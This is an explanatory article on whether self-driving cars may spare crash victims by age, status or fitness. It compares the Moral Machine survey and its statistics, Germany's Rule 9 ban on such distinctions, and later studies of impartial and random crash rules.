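# Sparing People by Status, Age or Fitness: Survey Preferences and Anti-Discrimination Rules

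## A survey of crash choices and a rule that contradicts it

The people who write a self-driving car's software, and the authorities that license it, decide in advance how the car will behave when it can no longer avoid a crash. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have argued about whether the software may take into account the possible victims' age, fitness or social status. Large surveys suggest that many people think this is acceptable. A German government commission decided against allowing it in 2017, and German and EU law have since banned it.

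One case shows the conflict. A car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing, where a homeless man is walking across its lane and an executive across the next. The car will kill the homeless man if it stays in its lane and the executive if it swerves. The two men are the same age, and both are crossing alone on a green light.

In June 2016 a group of researchers put dilemmas of this kind online. Visitors to their site, the Moral Machine, saw two outcomes at a time and had to click on the one they preferred. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analyzed about 40 million answers and found the strongest preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear, so a program that copied these answers would, other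 things being equal, run over a homeless person to spare an executive.

The German transport minister appointed his Ethics Commission in the same summer. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop. Rule 9 of the commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) forbids "any distinction based on personal features" in accidents that the car cannot avoid. The features listed in brackets are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Social status is not among them, but the word "any" suggests that the list only gives examples and that the ban also covers the executive and the homeless man. The same rule leaves room for programming that reduces the number of injuries in general.

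Rule 9 excludes one kind of reason for choosing which of the two men the car should hit, but it does not settle the choice. A program that held its lane whoever was standing there would comply. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that one could also read equal treatment as a demand to give everyone the same chance of survival, which here would mean something like tossing a coin. The commission instead ruled that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

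### The terms, applied to the case

A *crowd preference* is a pattern that researchers find by adding up many people's answers, and it can exist even if most of those people don't share it. Suppose that 100 people judge the case above. Thirty always save the executive because he is an executive, while the other seventy ignore status and split evenly. The executive survives in 65 of the 100 answers, so the data show a clear crowd preference for executives, although fewer than a third of the respondents prefer them.

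*Personal features* are facts about who someone is, such as age, sex, body weight, or, for the two men in the opening case, having a senior job or no home. *Situational features* are facts about the crash, such as how many people stand in each lane and whether the car has to swerve to reach them. The only situational difference in the opening case is that the car would have to leave its lane to hit the executive. Someone who wants the car to go straight may therefore have no view about homeless people, which is one reason a single answer reveals so little about the person who gave it.

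*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of such a feature, as a program would if it gave the homeless man a lower score for being homeless. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that happens to burden people with the feature more. For example, a program might always steer towards the side of the road with fewer people, without using status at all. If people who sleep rough are more often alone at the roadside at night than executives are, the program will steer towards them more often. Rule 9 clearly covers the program that scores people by status, but it is much less obvious that its wording covers the program that only counts people.

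Finally, a *rights constraint* is a limit on how anyone may treat a person, and it applies no matter how many others would prefer otherwise. The commission, whose reasons rest on human dignity, compared such limits with the ban on torturing people in custody, and Savulescu and colleagues call Rule 9 Kantian for the same reason. If the homeless man has such a right, it doesn't matter whether 51 or 99 per cent of respondents would rather save the executive, though the percentage might matter if he has only a strong interest in equal treatment.

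### What people prefer, whether it is prejudice, and whether it may decide

Arguments about the two men tend to mix up three questions: what people prefer, whether that preference is prejudiced, and whether engineers may program cars to follow it. Answering one of these doesn't settle the other two.

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so their answers may not represent public preferences, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies want. Even a perfect sample would not show whether a preference is prejudiced, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. One visitor may save the executive because they believe more people depend on him, while another may simply look down on the homeless. The survey offers some indirect evidence about these reasons, since respondents from countries with greater economic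 inequality favoured high-status characters more. The researchers suggested that everyday experience of inequality may influence people's moral judgements, or that egalitarian norms may shape both the economy and the answers. Prejudice is compatible with either explanation, but neither proves that it was the reason for people's choices.

A public preference does not justify a policy without further argument. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether a car should save members of the respondent's own ethnic group first, which was not part of the Moral Machine survey. Smaller studies have found that some people do discriminate by race or social class in trolley-style dilemmas. (In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one.) Nobody supposes that a government should act on a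 preference for one's own ethnic group, even a strong one.

A preference can also make bad policy without being prejudiced. In an earlier survey by members of the Moral Machine team, 76 per cent of participants favoured cars that would save the most lives. But when asked what they would buy, they gave a rating of 50 out of 100 to a car that protected them and their families, and a median of 19 to one that would sacrifice them. Wanting to protect one's children isn't bigoted, but Savulescu and colleagues advise against letting owners choose their own settings, because what suits each buyer could leave everybody worse off.

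Scholars disagree about how much weight public opinion should still carry. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's work "useless" for deciding whom a car should spare. Savulescu and colleagues think that goes too far, because ethicists do not agree on a theory that could replace public opinion, and in a democracy public support is at least some reason for adopting a policy. A shorter piece, *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019), argues that policymakers should first screen a preference for bias, and then follow it only as far as it agrees with major ethical theories. On this view, a survey's large size is a reason to consider its results but not enough to justify adopting them.

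### What the Moral Machine's authors made of the clash

The survey team has repeatedly declined to argue that majority preference should determine the rules. In their 2018 paper, which cites Rule 9 by number, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preference for sparing the young "clearly clashes" with the rule, but that policymakers need not therefore let cars favour children, or athletes over overweight people, or executives over homeless people. They said a government that gives children no priority must be ready to explain why, and to face a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills children in such a dilemma.

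That warning is about children. The paper predicts no similar outcry if a car fails to save an executive, and one is hard to imagine. The practical reason to heed the survey is that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. That reason is strongest for age and very weak for status.

Two later articles go further in the same direction. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) says that policy experts should regulate ethical trade-offs rather than leave them to a referendum, but that experts who depart from public opinion must still think about how they will justify it. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by members of the team for Behavioral Scientist, acknowledges that racist and sexist attitudes would be a terrible foundation for a machine's choices and opposes handing engineers the survey's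 results to code.

They did keep a more active role for the public, which was to break ties when experts cannot agree. Their example was Rule 9, which permits programming that lowers the number of injuries but forbids offsetting victims against one another. The complaint has some merit, and the commission admitted that it had reached no full consensus on numbers. However, its members recorded no such disagreement about personal features, so the public's tie-breaking role does not apply to them.

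### How realistic the dilemma is

Almost everything in the opening case is unlikely. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 and listed its assumptions: the car approaches a crossing at an unsafe speed, its brakes fail, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stand there as if paralysed. Nobody knows how often anything close to this happens, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and those who survive may never have noticed one.

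The case also assumes information that the car does not have. In the Moral Machine, the characters' identities and deaths were both certain, which Awad and colleagues called "technologically unrealistic". In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) object in particular to using gender and social status, because the law prohibits it and the cars lack the technical means. A camera can detect a person's small size far more easily than their occupation. The Ethics Commission likewise accepted that no car yet had the information to forecast reliably how a crash would harm each person.

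Some writers conclude that the whole discussion is misplaced. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from the physics of tyres that, given how little the car will know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. This is a good answer for most emergencies, but it requires working brakes, which the car in the opening case lacks. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that any real car will ever have to solve a trolley problem and suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring such cases, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument".

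Recent crashes seem closer to what the sceptics describe. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the company said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact; police said that first responders reported no injuries, and the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation. No one had to choose between two victims, and the dispute was over braking and whether the car should have been in that position at all. The safety engineer Philip Koopman raised the point about this crash and another that month, in which a driver opened a car door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman noted that both companies were careful to say that the conflict had arisen "suddenly".

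Even if such emergencies are rare, a rule is needed because cars are programmed before they happen. Luetge (2017), a member of the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that programmers have to deal with unavoidable accidents when they write the software. Cars' current inability to detect status is not a lasting safeguard, since the commission expected sensors to get better at telling road users apart. A ban is also easier to write than a ranking, because engineers can leave a piece of information out of the calculation, whereas the commission held in Rule 8 that no one can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

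Awad and colleagues describe an ordinary driving decision in which a car is in a middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. Moving a few inches away from the truck reduces the danger to the car's passengers but increases the danger to the cyclist, and over millions of miles such small shifts determine who dies. They imagine conventional cars that kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, and two programs that would each reduce the total from 100 to 20. Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Judged only by total deaths, the programs are equally good, but 79 of the 80 people saved by Program B are passengers.

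Researchers already design software that makes such allocations explicitly. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that scores each path by total risk, protection of the worst-off person and equal treatment, among other things, and weights the scores. The calculations are uncertain even without bias. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that the risk a car calculates generally differs from the risk other road users face.

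Personal features could enter through the weights. Suppose that one path gives the executive a 2 per cent chance of dying and the other gives the homeless man a 3 per cent chance. A planner that counts both men equally takes the path that endangers the executive. If a programmer counts the executive double, the comparison becomes 4 against 3, and the car takes the path on which a death is more likely. The preference for executives then changes the car's path even though the car is not choosing which man dies. The commission's Rule 9 would require equal weights only if the accident were already unavoidable, and at a risk of 2 or 3 per cent it usually is not.

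## What people choose when one of two groups must die

A programmer who wanted to count an executive's life double would need an estimate of how much more people value executives than homeless people. The Moral Machine is the largest source of such estimates, but what its figures mean depends on how the researchers built the dilemmas and combined the answers.

### How the Moral Machine worked

Awad and colleagues analyzed 39.6 million answers from about 2.3 million people who visited the site between its opening and 20 December 2017. Every dilemma was a *forced choice*, a question that can only be answered by sacrificing one of two people or groups. The car was certain to kill one group if it stayed on course and the other if it swerved. Visitors could not tell the car to ignore who the victims were, although most participants in *life and death decisions* chose this when they could.

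Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters. The characters included an ordinary man and woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy and a girl, an elderly man and woman, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The rest were male and female versions of an executive, a doctor, an athlete and a person the researchers called "large".

The dilemmas came in sessions of 13. Two tested each of six factors (sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters), and one was entirely random. In every dilemma the site also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was riding in it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That made nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

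In dilemmas about fitness, the two groups were the same size and had the same mix of sexes, but each member of one group was fitter than a counterpart in the other. A large man might be paired with an ordinary man or a male athlete, and an ordinary woman with a female athlete. Dilemmas about age paired people the same way, using children, adults and elderly people. The published preference for "the young" therefore includes choices between a middle-aged woman and an old one, as well as choices between a girl and an old woman.

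Status was harder to isolate. Awad and colleagues had put homeless people and criminals on the lowest of three levels, and pregnant women, doctors and executives on the highest. But people may save a doctor for the sake of future patients, or sacrifice a criminal because of the crime, rather than because of status. For the published result, the researchers kept only the homeless people and the executives. They report that including the other characters made little difference.

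By default, visitors saw only the pictures and had to click a button to read who the characters were. Those who read the descriptions showed stronger preferences, so the published figures may understate preferences about features that are hard to recognize in a small drawing. But people who read the descriptions may already care more about who the victims are.

### What the average marginal component effect measures

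The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many features at once and works out the influence of each from people's choices. Its main measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced in 2014. It is the probability of being spared with a feature minus the probability of being spared with its opposite, averaged over all other features. For age:

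AMCE = Σ p(t) × [P(spared | young, t) − P(spared | old, t)]

Here t is one combination of the other circumstances, such as crossing on a green light in the lane ahead, and p(t) is its weight in the average. P(spared | young, t) is the share of young groups in those circumstances that visitors spared.

To see how the averaging works, suppose that only the traffic lights vary, and that one group always has a green light and the other a red one. Visitors spare the young group 90 per cent of the time when it has the green light and 60 per cent when it has the red. The old group therefore survives 40 per cent of the time on green and 10 per cent on red. The young group's survival rate is 50 points higher under either light, so the average difference, which is the AMCE for youth, is 0.50 and does not include the effect of the lights.

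An AMCE runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the feature has no systematic effect on the choice (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*). Moral Machine dilemmas about age always set a younger group against an older one, so if visitors spared the younger group in a share p of cases, they spared the older group in the remaining 1 − p, and the AMCE is the difference, 2p − 1. Worldwide, the AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time.

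The paper shows the worldwide effects of status and fitness only as bars on a chart, without giving numbers. Of the nine factors on the chart, age has the third strongest effect, followed by crossing legally, status and fitness. The charts for individual countries give a rough idea of the size of each effect.

| Preference | AMCE in individual countries, roughly | How often the favoured group survived |
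|---|---|---|
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80% |
| Executives over homeless people | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63% |

At the bottom of the range for fitness, visitors' choices between athletes and large people were not far from a coin toss.

The figures also depend on which groups the site paired. Late in the project, the researchers added some dilemmas in which both groups were alike, such as old people against old people. Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results and noted that including them with equal weight would have halved the AMCEs for age, fitness, status, sex and species, but not changed the AMCE for the number of lives. Age would then have dropped from roughly level with the number of lives to far behind it, even though respondents' opinions were the same. Comparing age with fitness, which the site tested in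 the same way, is therefore safer than comparing either with the number of lives.

Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters, using only the fully random dilemmas. They compared how often visitors spared each character, standing alone, with how often they spared a lone ordinary adult. The baby came first, followed by the girl, the boy, the pregnant woman and the two doctors. The next seven, in order, were the female athlete, female executive, male athlete, male executive, large woman, large man and homeless person. The old man and old woman came below the homeless person, and only the dog, the criminal and the cat ranked lower.

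A girl survived 15 percentage points more often than an ordinary adult. This is smaller than the AMCE of 0.49 for age because it measures a different comparison. The girl was set against random groups, often with more than one member, and many visitors must have simply saved the larger group. In the same ranking, executives and athletes fared about equally well, and old people fared worse than homeless people.

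### Why an AMCE does not prove a majority

An AMCE can be positive even when most respondents ignore the feature, because it combines how many people care about the feature with how strongly it sways them. Suppose ten respondents each judge 100 dilemmas between an executive and a homeless person. Four always spare the executive, and the other six ignore status and spare each side half the time. Executives survive in 400 + 300 = 700 of the 1,000 dilemmas and homeless people in the other 300, so the AMCE is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, a typical value for a country in the Moral Machine.

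The same 0.40 would appear if all ten respondents mildly preferred executives, sparing them 70 times out of 100. So an AMCE of 0.40 could mean that anywhere from four in ten people to all of them favour executives. It can't be fewer than four, because each respondent who favours executives adds at most one tenth to the average, and the others add nothing. In general, if everyone answers equally often, the AMCE is the smallest share of respondents who could hold the preference. That minimum is 49 per cent for age and falls to about 5 per cent for fitness in some countries.

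An average marginal component effect (AMCE) can indicate a preference for sparing one group even when most respondents would spare the other, all else being equal. For example, ten respondents might each judge 100 dilemmas between an executive and a homeless person. Four always spare the executive. The other six have some sympathy for the homeless person, but they decide 90 of their dilemmas on other grounds, such as the traffic lights or the number of victims, and these split evenly. They spare the homeless person in the remaining ten, where only status differs. Each of the six therefore spares the executive 45 times. Executives survive in 400 + 270 = 670 of the 1,000 dilemmas and the AMCE is 0.34, yet if the ten voted on a case where only status differed, the homeless person would win by six votes to four.

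In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved that this can happen in any survey of this type, even if every respondent chooses rationally. They were writing about political scientists, who often take a positive AMCE for a candidate's feature to mean that most voters want it. They also gave a method for calculating the smallest and largest share of respondents who could prefer a feature.

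The Moral Machine's data can't narrow the range much, because each person answered few questions. The average visitor made about 17 decisions, of which only two or three concerned status, and the lights, the lanes and the passengers also varied. Someone who ignores status will still save the higher-status side in both of two decisions a quarter of the time. To find out how many people actually prefer to save an executive, researchers would have to ask each person many questions about status, or ask directly about their preference.

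Visitors spared executives more often than homeless people, but the data do not show that most visitors wanted a car to do so. Most visitors very likely favoured the young over the old, since the share who did is at least 49 per cent, and it is that low only if all of them favoured the young without exception.

### Who answered

About 70 per cent of the visitors who gave their details were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues tested whether this affected the results by reweighting the American respondents to match the US census on age, sex, income and education. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This test assumes that people who play a game about fatal car crashes think like others of the same age, sex, income and education, which nobody has shown.

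Repeat players could also have distorted the results. After each session the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how they compared with everyone else, and some may have played again to get a more flattering profile. The researchers repeated the analysis using only each visitor's first complete session, and again the direction and order of the effects did not change.

Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. The researchers split them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and every group leaned the same way on all nine factors. People who earned less than $10,000 a year and people who earned more than $80,000 both favoured executives over homeless people, so this preference is unlikely to come only from well-off people favouring others like themselves.

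Older respondents also favoured the young, but the "older" group was the oldest quarter of a very young sample. Kim and colleagues, who used the same divisions to test whether language models answer as people do, give the group's age range as 32 to 75. The result is therefore mostly about people in their thirties and forties, and we can't tell from it whether pensioners would want a car to sacrifice them for someone younger.

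### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated separate AMCEs for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used an algorithm to group the countries by similarity, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

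The preferences for young people and for people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people strongly compared with other countries. No country's AMCE for fitness was much above 0.25, so even in the countries where this preference was strongest, visitors spared the fitter side in only about five cases out of eight.

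*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. For sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. The gaps are smaller for status, where Mexico scores 0.63, the United States 0.52, China 0.43 and Japan 0.37. Even the country with the weakest preference for sparing the young had an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of around 0.4, which means that respondents there spared the younger group about 70 per cent of the time, so China's 0.10 does not indicate near indifference to age.

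Some of these differences correlate with features of the countries. The preference for the young was weaker in collectivist cultures, which the researchers connect with the respect for elders that these cultures expect. The preference for executives tended to be stronger in countries with more income inequality. The rank correlation across 98 countries was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, so inequality accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the countries' rankings on status. This does not settle whether inequality also discredits the preference.

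The preferences are also correlated across countries. Countries whose visitors favoured the young more tended to favour executives more (a correlation of 0.47), and those that favoured executives more tended to favour the fit more (0.34). Status mattered less where visitors were more inclined to let the car stay on course (−0.40). This may be because people in some places are more willing to choose between victims on any basis, while others prefer to let the car stay on course. The correlations can't confirm this explanation, but they are a reason not to treat each national figure as a separate judgement about age, status or fitness.

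The figures are also imprecise for small countries. A country with 101 respondents provides between 200 and 250 answers about fitness, so its margin of error is about 0.13 in either direction, more than half the gap between the countries with the weakest and strongest preferences for sparing the fit. The clusters are more reliable than the position of any one small country because they pool many countries and broadly match cultural groupings that other researchers drew from different data.

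### Surveys on age and experiments in virtual reality

Researchers had asked people whom to save long before the Moral Machine, but usually about only one or two features at a time. Awad and colleagues cite surveys from 2008 and 2010 on whether people would rather save the young than the old. Such narrow surveys can't compare age with the Moral Machine's eight other factors, but they let researchers ask each person about the same feature repeatedly. Researchers need those repeated answers to tell whether most people share a preference or a minority holds it strongly.

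Another worry is that clicking on cartoons has little to do with what people would do on a road. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues tested this at Osnabrück University in 2019, in *How does the method change what we measure?* In their first study, 85 people with an average age of 23 saw the road from the driver's position and chose which of two obstacles to spare, each a single child, adult, elderly person or animal. About half wore a virtual-reality headset and had around four seconds to decide, while the rest sat at a screen with no time limit. Everyone judged 20 dilemmas shown in a realistic 3D scene and 20 presented as words on a grey background.

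The second study left out the animals. Its 93 participants, whose average age was 21, wore headsets. In some rounds they had about four seconds to choose, and in others they had 1.2 seconds in the 3D scene or 1.6 seconds with text.

Across both studies, participants saved children in about 90 per cent of cases, elderly people in about 10 per cent and female characters in about 60 per cent. People who had barely a second to react chose much the same as people who had unlimited time. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that the methods measure very similar things, although earlier comparisons using classic moral dilemmas had found large gaps between what people did in virtual reality and what they chose on paper.

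The 90 per cent is also some evidence that most people prefer to spare the young. If participants without a preference for children save them at most half the time, at least 80 per cent of the group must have had that preference. However, the participants were mostly students at one German university, and young people are probably less likely than older people to object to saving the young. The gap between children and the elderly is wider than in the Moral Machine, but these students did not necessarily care more about age. They were choosing between two individuals, with no passengers, traffic lights or larger groups to influence their choice.

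Neither study included executives, homeless people, athletes or overweight people, so the headsets tell us nothing about status or fitness.

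## What people choose when they may refuse to distinguish

Visitors to the Moral Machine and the students in Osnabrück could not answer that a car should ignore who its victims are. In April 2019, Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, added that answer as an *impartiality option*. Their paper, *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), argued that making people choose between killing men and killing women assumes that the car should tell the two apart. For most features, the majority of respondents chose the impartiality option.

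### Bigman and Gray's three studies

The first study used online panels in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 3,000 people took part, and 2,352 passed the attention checks. Bigman and Gray asked them how self-driving cars should be programmed, instead of showing them pictures of complicated crashes. There was one question for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. The question about age was whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or kill elderly people to save children. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had only those two answers, while the others could also choose to have cars treat both groups' lives equally.

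When forced to choose whom cars should save, 96.1 per cent of respondents chose children over elderly people, and 87.7 per cent chose women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 77.3 per cent chose it for children and elderly people, and 97.9 per cent chose it for men and women.

Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the two halves should hold much the same opinions. If so, at least 85 per cent of people would save a woman if they had to choose and would also prefer a car that ignored sex (87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6). For age, the overlap is at least 73 per cent. Most people seem to rely on these features only when the survey leaves them no other option.

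The large forced majority for women also suggests a stronger preference than people may have, because a question about sex alone counts even a very slight leaning as a full vote. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the Moral Machine's worldwide AMCE for sparing women as 0.12, which means that visitors spared the female side in only 56 per cent of cases.

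The study also helps with a gap in the Moral Machine's data, which could not show what pensioners think. About a quarter of Bigman and Gray's recruits were 58 or older, and only 3.9 per cent of the people who had to choose saved the elderly. Even if everyone in that 3.9 per cent was 58 or older, they would be only about a sixth of their age group, so most of the older recruits who had to choose must have saved the children too.

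The attention checks could have inflated support for equal treatment. One of them asked whether the survey had offered equal treatment as an answer, and people with no interest in that answer may well have forgotten it. But the effect can't be large enough to reverse the result. Even if all 647 people who failed a check had seen the three answers and rejected equal treatment, it would still have won 64 per cent of answers on sex and just over 50 per cent on age.

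Bigman and Gray worried instead that their third answer did not mention killing. In July 2019 they asked 843 Americans the same questions with a new third answer, which was that the car should decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", or whichever feature the question was about. This time 92.6 per cent wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8 per cent fitness and 84.7 per cent status, but only 61.1 per cent wanted them to ignore age.

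Participants did not always pick the third answer. In the same survey, 53.1 per cent wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it, and 81.6 per cent wanted them to save the larger group. Someone who picked the third answer only because equality sounds good would have picked it for those questions too.

In the remaining study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One used only situational features, and the other used personal features as well. The car that ignored personal features won 89.9 per cent of the votes. Although the study was meant to confirm the case against forced choices, it also forced a choice, and neither car matched the views of a person who wanted cars to favour children but found the rest repugnant. The result is therefore good evidence that people oppose using the full set of personal features, but weak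 evidence about any one of them.

### The missing word "kill"

The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of Nature. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that their visitors could not say that a feature should not count, but objected that the alternative had its own bias. Two of the answer options in the first study described a killing, while the third promised only equal treatment. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

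They also used Bigman and Gray's own figures to show that wording mattered. On half of the eight questions, the new third answer drew 16 to 27 percentage points less support than the old one. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 points for age and by 22 for the number of lives (from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent), but by only 5 for sex. So the older, friendlier wording probably raised support for equal treatment mostly on questions where many people actually preferred to spare one side.

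The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, however, because the participants changed as well. The original question went to panels resembling the American and British populations, and the reworded one went to American users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Those users were 35 years old on average, so some of the drop may come from asking younger people.

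Awad and colleagues also defended their method by pointing out that every Moral Machine dilemma varied at least two things, so a visitor who thought that cars should ignore age could have ignored it and decided by the lane or the traffic lights. If millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine factors instead of near the top. That is true, but the defence works only if people who want cars to ignore age also ignore it themselves when a survey shows them a child and an old man. Bigman and Gray's overlap of 73 per cent suggests that many of them won't.

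The two sides were closer than they appear in the exchange. Bigman and Gray did not deny that people discriminate. They imagined a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, and said the results might well reveal racial bias without showing that anyone wants racist cars on the road. Awad and colleagues accepted that the two methods might be measuring different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled.

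### The Moral Machine's own sliders

The reply also included new data from the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, the site had invited visitors to help explain their decisions, and those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The slider for age ran from a baby to an elderly person. Visitors who thought age should not matter could leave the slider in the middle or move it there, without having to choose an option described in loaded words.

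The site set each slider's starting position using an estimate from the visitor's own choices. More than 99 per cent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left 585,531 sets of answers. Most age sliders leaned clearly towards the young, which matched people's choices in the dilemmas. For both fitness and sex, the most common position was the middle. Awad and colleagues had already found only weak preferences about these two features, so they counted this as agreement too.

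Status was the exception, because visitors' choices in the dilemmas favoured high-status characters but the most common slider position was equality. The team concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias against people of low status, and that the same visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that the sliders understate the wish for equal treatment, because people may not like to contradict answers they gave a minute earlier. If so, the age result is less convincing, but the status result is more convincing, because many visitors moved the status slider away from the executive even though leaving it near there would have looked more consistent. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at people who had moved a given slider.

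Only volunteers used the sliders, and although the middle was the most common position, a majority may not have chosen it. Still, no other study of these features let so many people see an estimate of their own preferences and correct it.

### Why impartiality needs a further rule

A request for equal treatment, like Rule 9, specifies what the car must ignore but not where it should steer. The software could keep the car in its lane, choose a lane at random, or alternate, killing the person in the car's lane in one such crash and the person in the adjacent lane in the next.

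Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) prefer the word "impartiality" to "equality" in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They follow the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. Staying in the lane is impartial in this sense, but it does not give everyone an equal chance. People who hear "treat them equally" may have either idea in mind.

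The rules can also lead to different choices when the groups differ in size. If one person stands on one side and three on the other, a coin toss gives both sides the same chance of being spared. A rule to save as many lives as possible would spare the three. That rule is also impartial, because it counts people regardless of who they are, but it does not settle the choice when the groups are the same size.

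Sometimes a program would need two rules at once. In another of their examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, both die. If it swerves left it kills only the child, and if it swerves right it kills only the mother. A rule to do nothing kills both of them, and a lottery over all three options does so a third of the time. A rule to save the most lives rules out staying on course but doesn't determine which way to swerve. Combining that rule with a coin toss between left and right always saves one of them, without taking age into account.

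In November 2023 the three researchers tested which rules people would accept by asking 102 participants about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third answer: inaction, a random choice or alternation. The alternation option explicitly mentioned both deaths, so it was close to the blunt wording that Awad and colleagues had asked for.

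Participants chose the impartial answer 89.5 per cent of the time when the choice was between the sexes, 73.5 per cent when it was between a doctor and a homeless person, and only 41.2 per cent when it was between ages. In the age dilemma, all the other answers saved the child. Across the three dilemmas, 76.1 per cent accepted impartiality when the rule was inaction, 67.0 per cent when it was a random choice and 61.1 per cent when it was alternation.

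The age result reverses the majority that Bigman, a member of both teams, had found in 2019. The sample was only 102 people, but chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The margin of error is at most about ten points either way, which would put support for ignoring age between 31 and 51 per cent, well below the earlier 61.1. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest that the concrete rules explain the difference. It is easier to agree that age shouldn't matter than that a car should run over a child because the child was in its lane.

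### Chance and outrage

Other researchers had assumed that people who want equal treatment want the choice made at random. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were morally outraged by vehicles programmed to deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the elderly, even when they would not have chosen to save that group themselves. They were less outraged by vehicles programmed to kill at random.

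The Moral Machine team warned of a backlash when a self-driving car kills children. That backlash is predictable, but the experiment suggests that people would also be outraged if the car had picked out an old woman to die in a child's place.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think people tolerate lotteries only because a lottery ignores who the victims are. Their results fit this reading. If people liked chance for its own sake, random choice should have been the most popular of the three rules, but it came nine points behind inaction. Paulo and colleagues suggest that inaction appeals to people because nobody has to make a deliberate decision to kill.

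A sizeable minority will accept a lottery even when it could kill more people. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) asked 389 Americans what an empty self-driving car should do if it had to kill either one pedestrian or two. The car could also choose at random, with a 50 per cent chance of each outcome. Of the respondents, 67.6 per cent wanted it to kill the one, and 30.6 per cent chose the lottery. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair had guessed that people might drop equal treatment once they understood that a lottery would often kill the larger group, and this survey suggests that most would.

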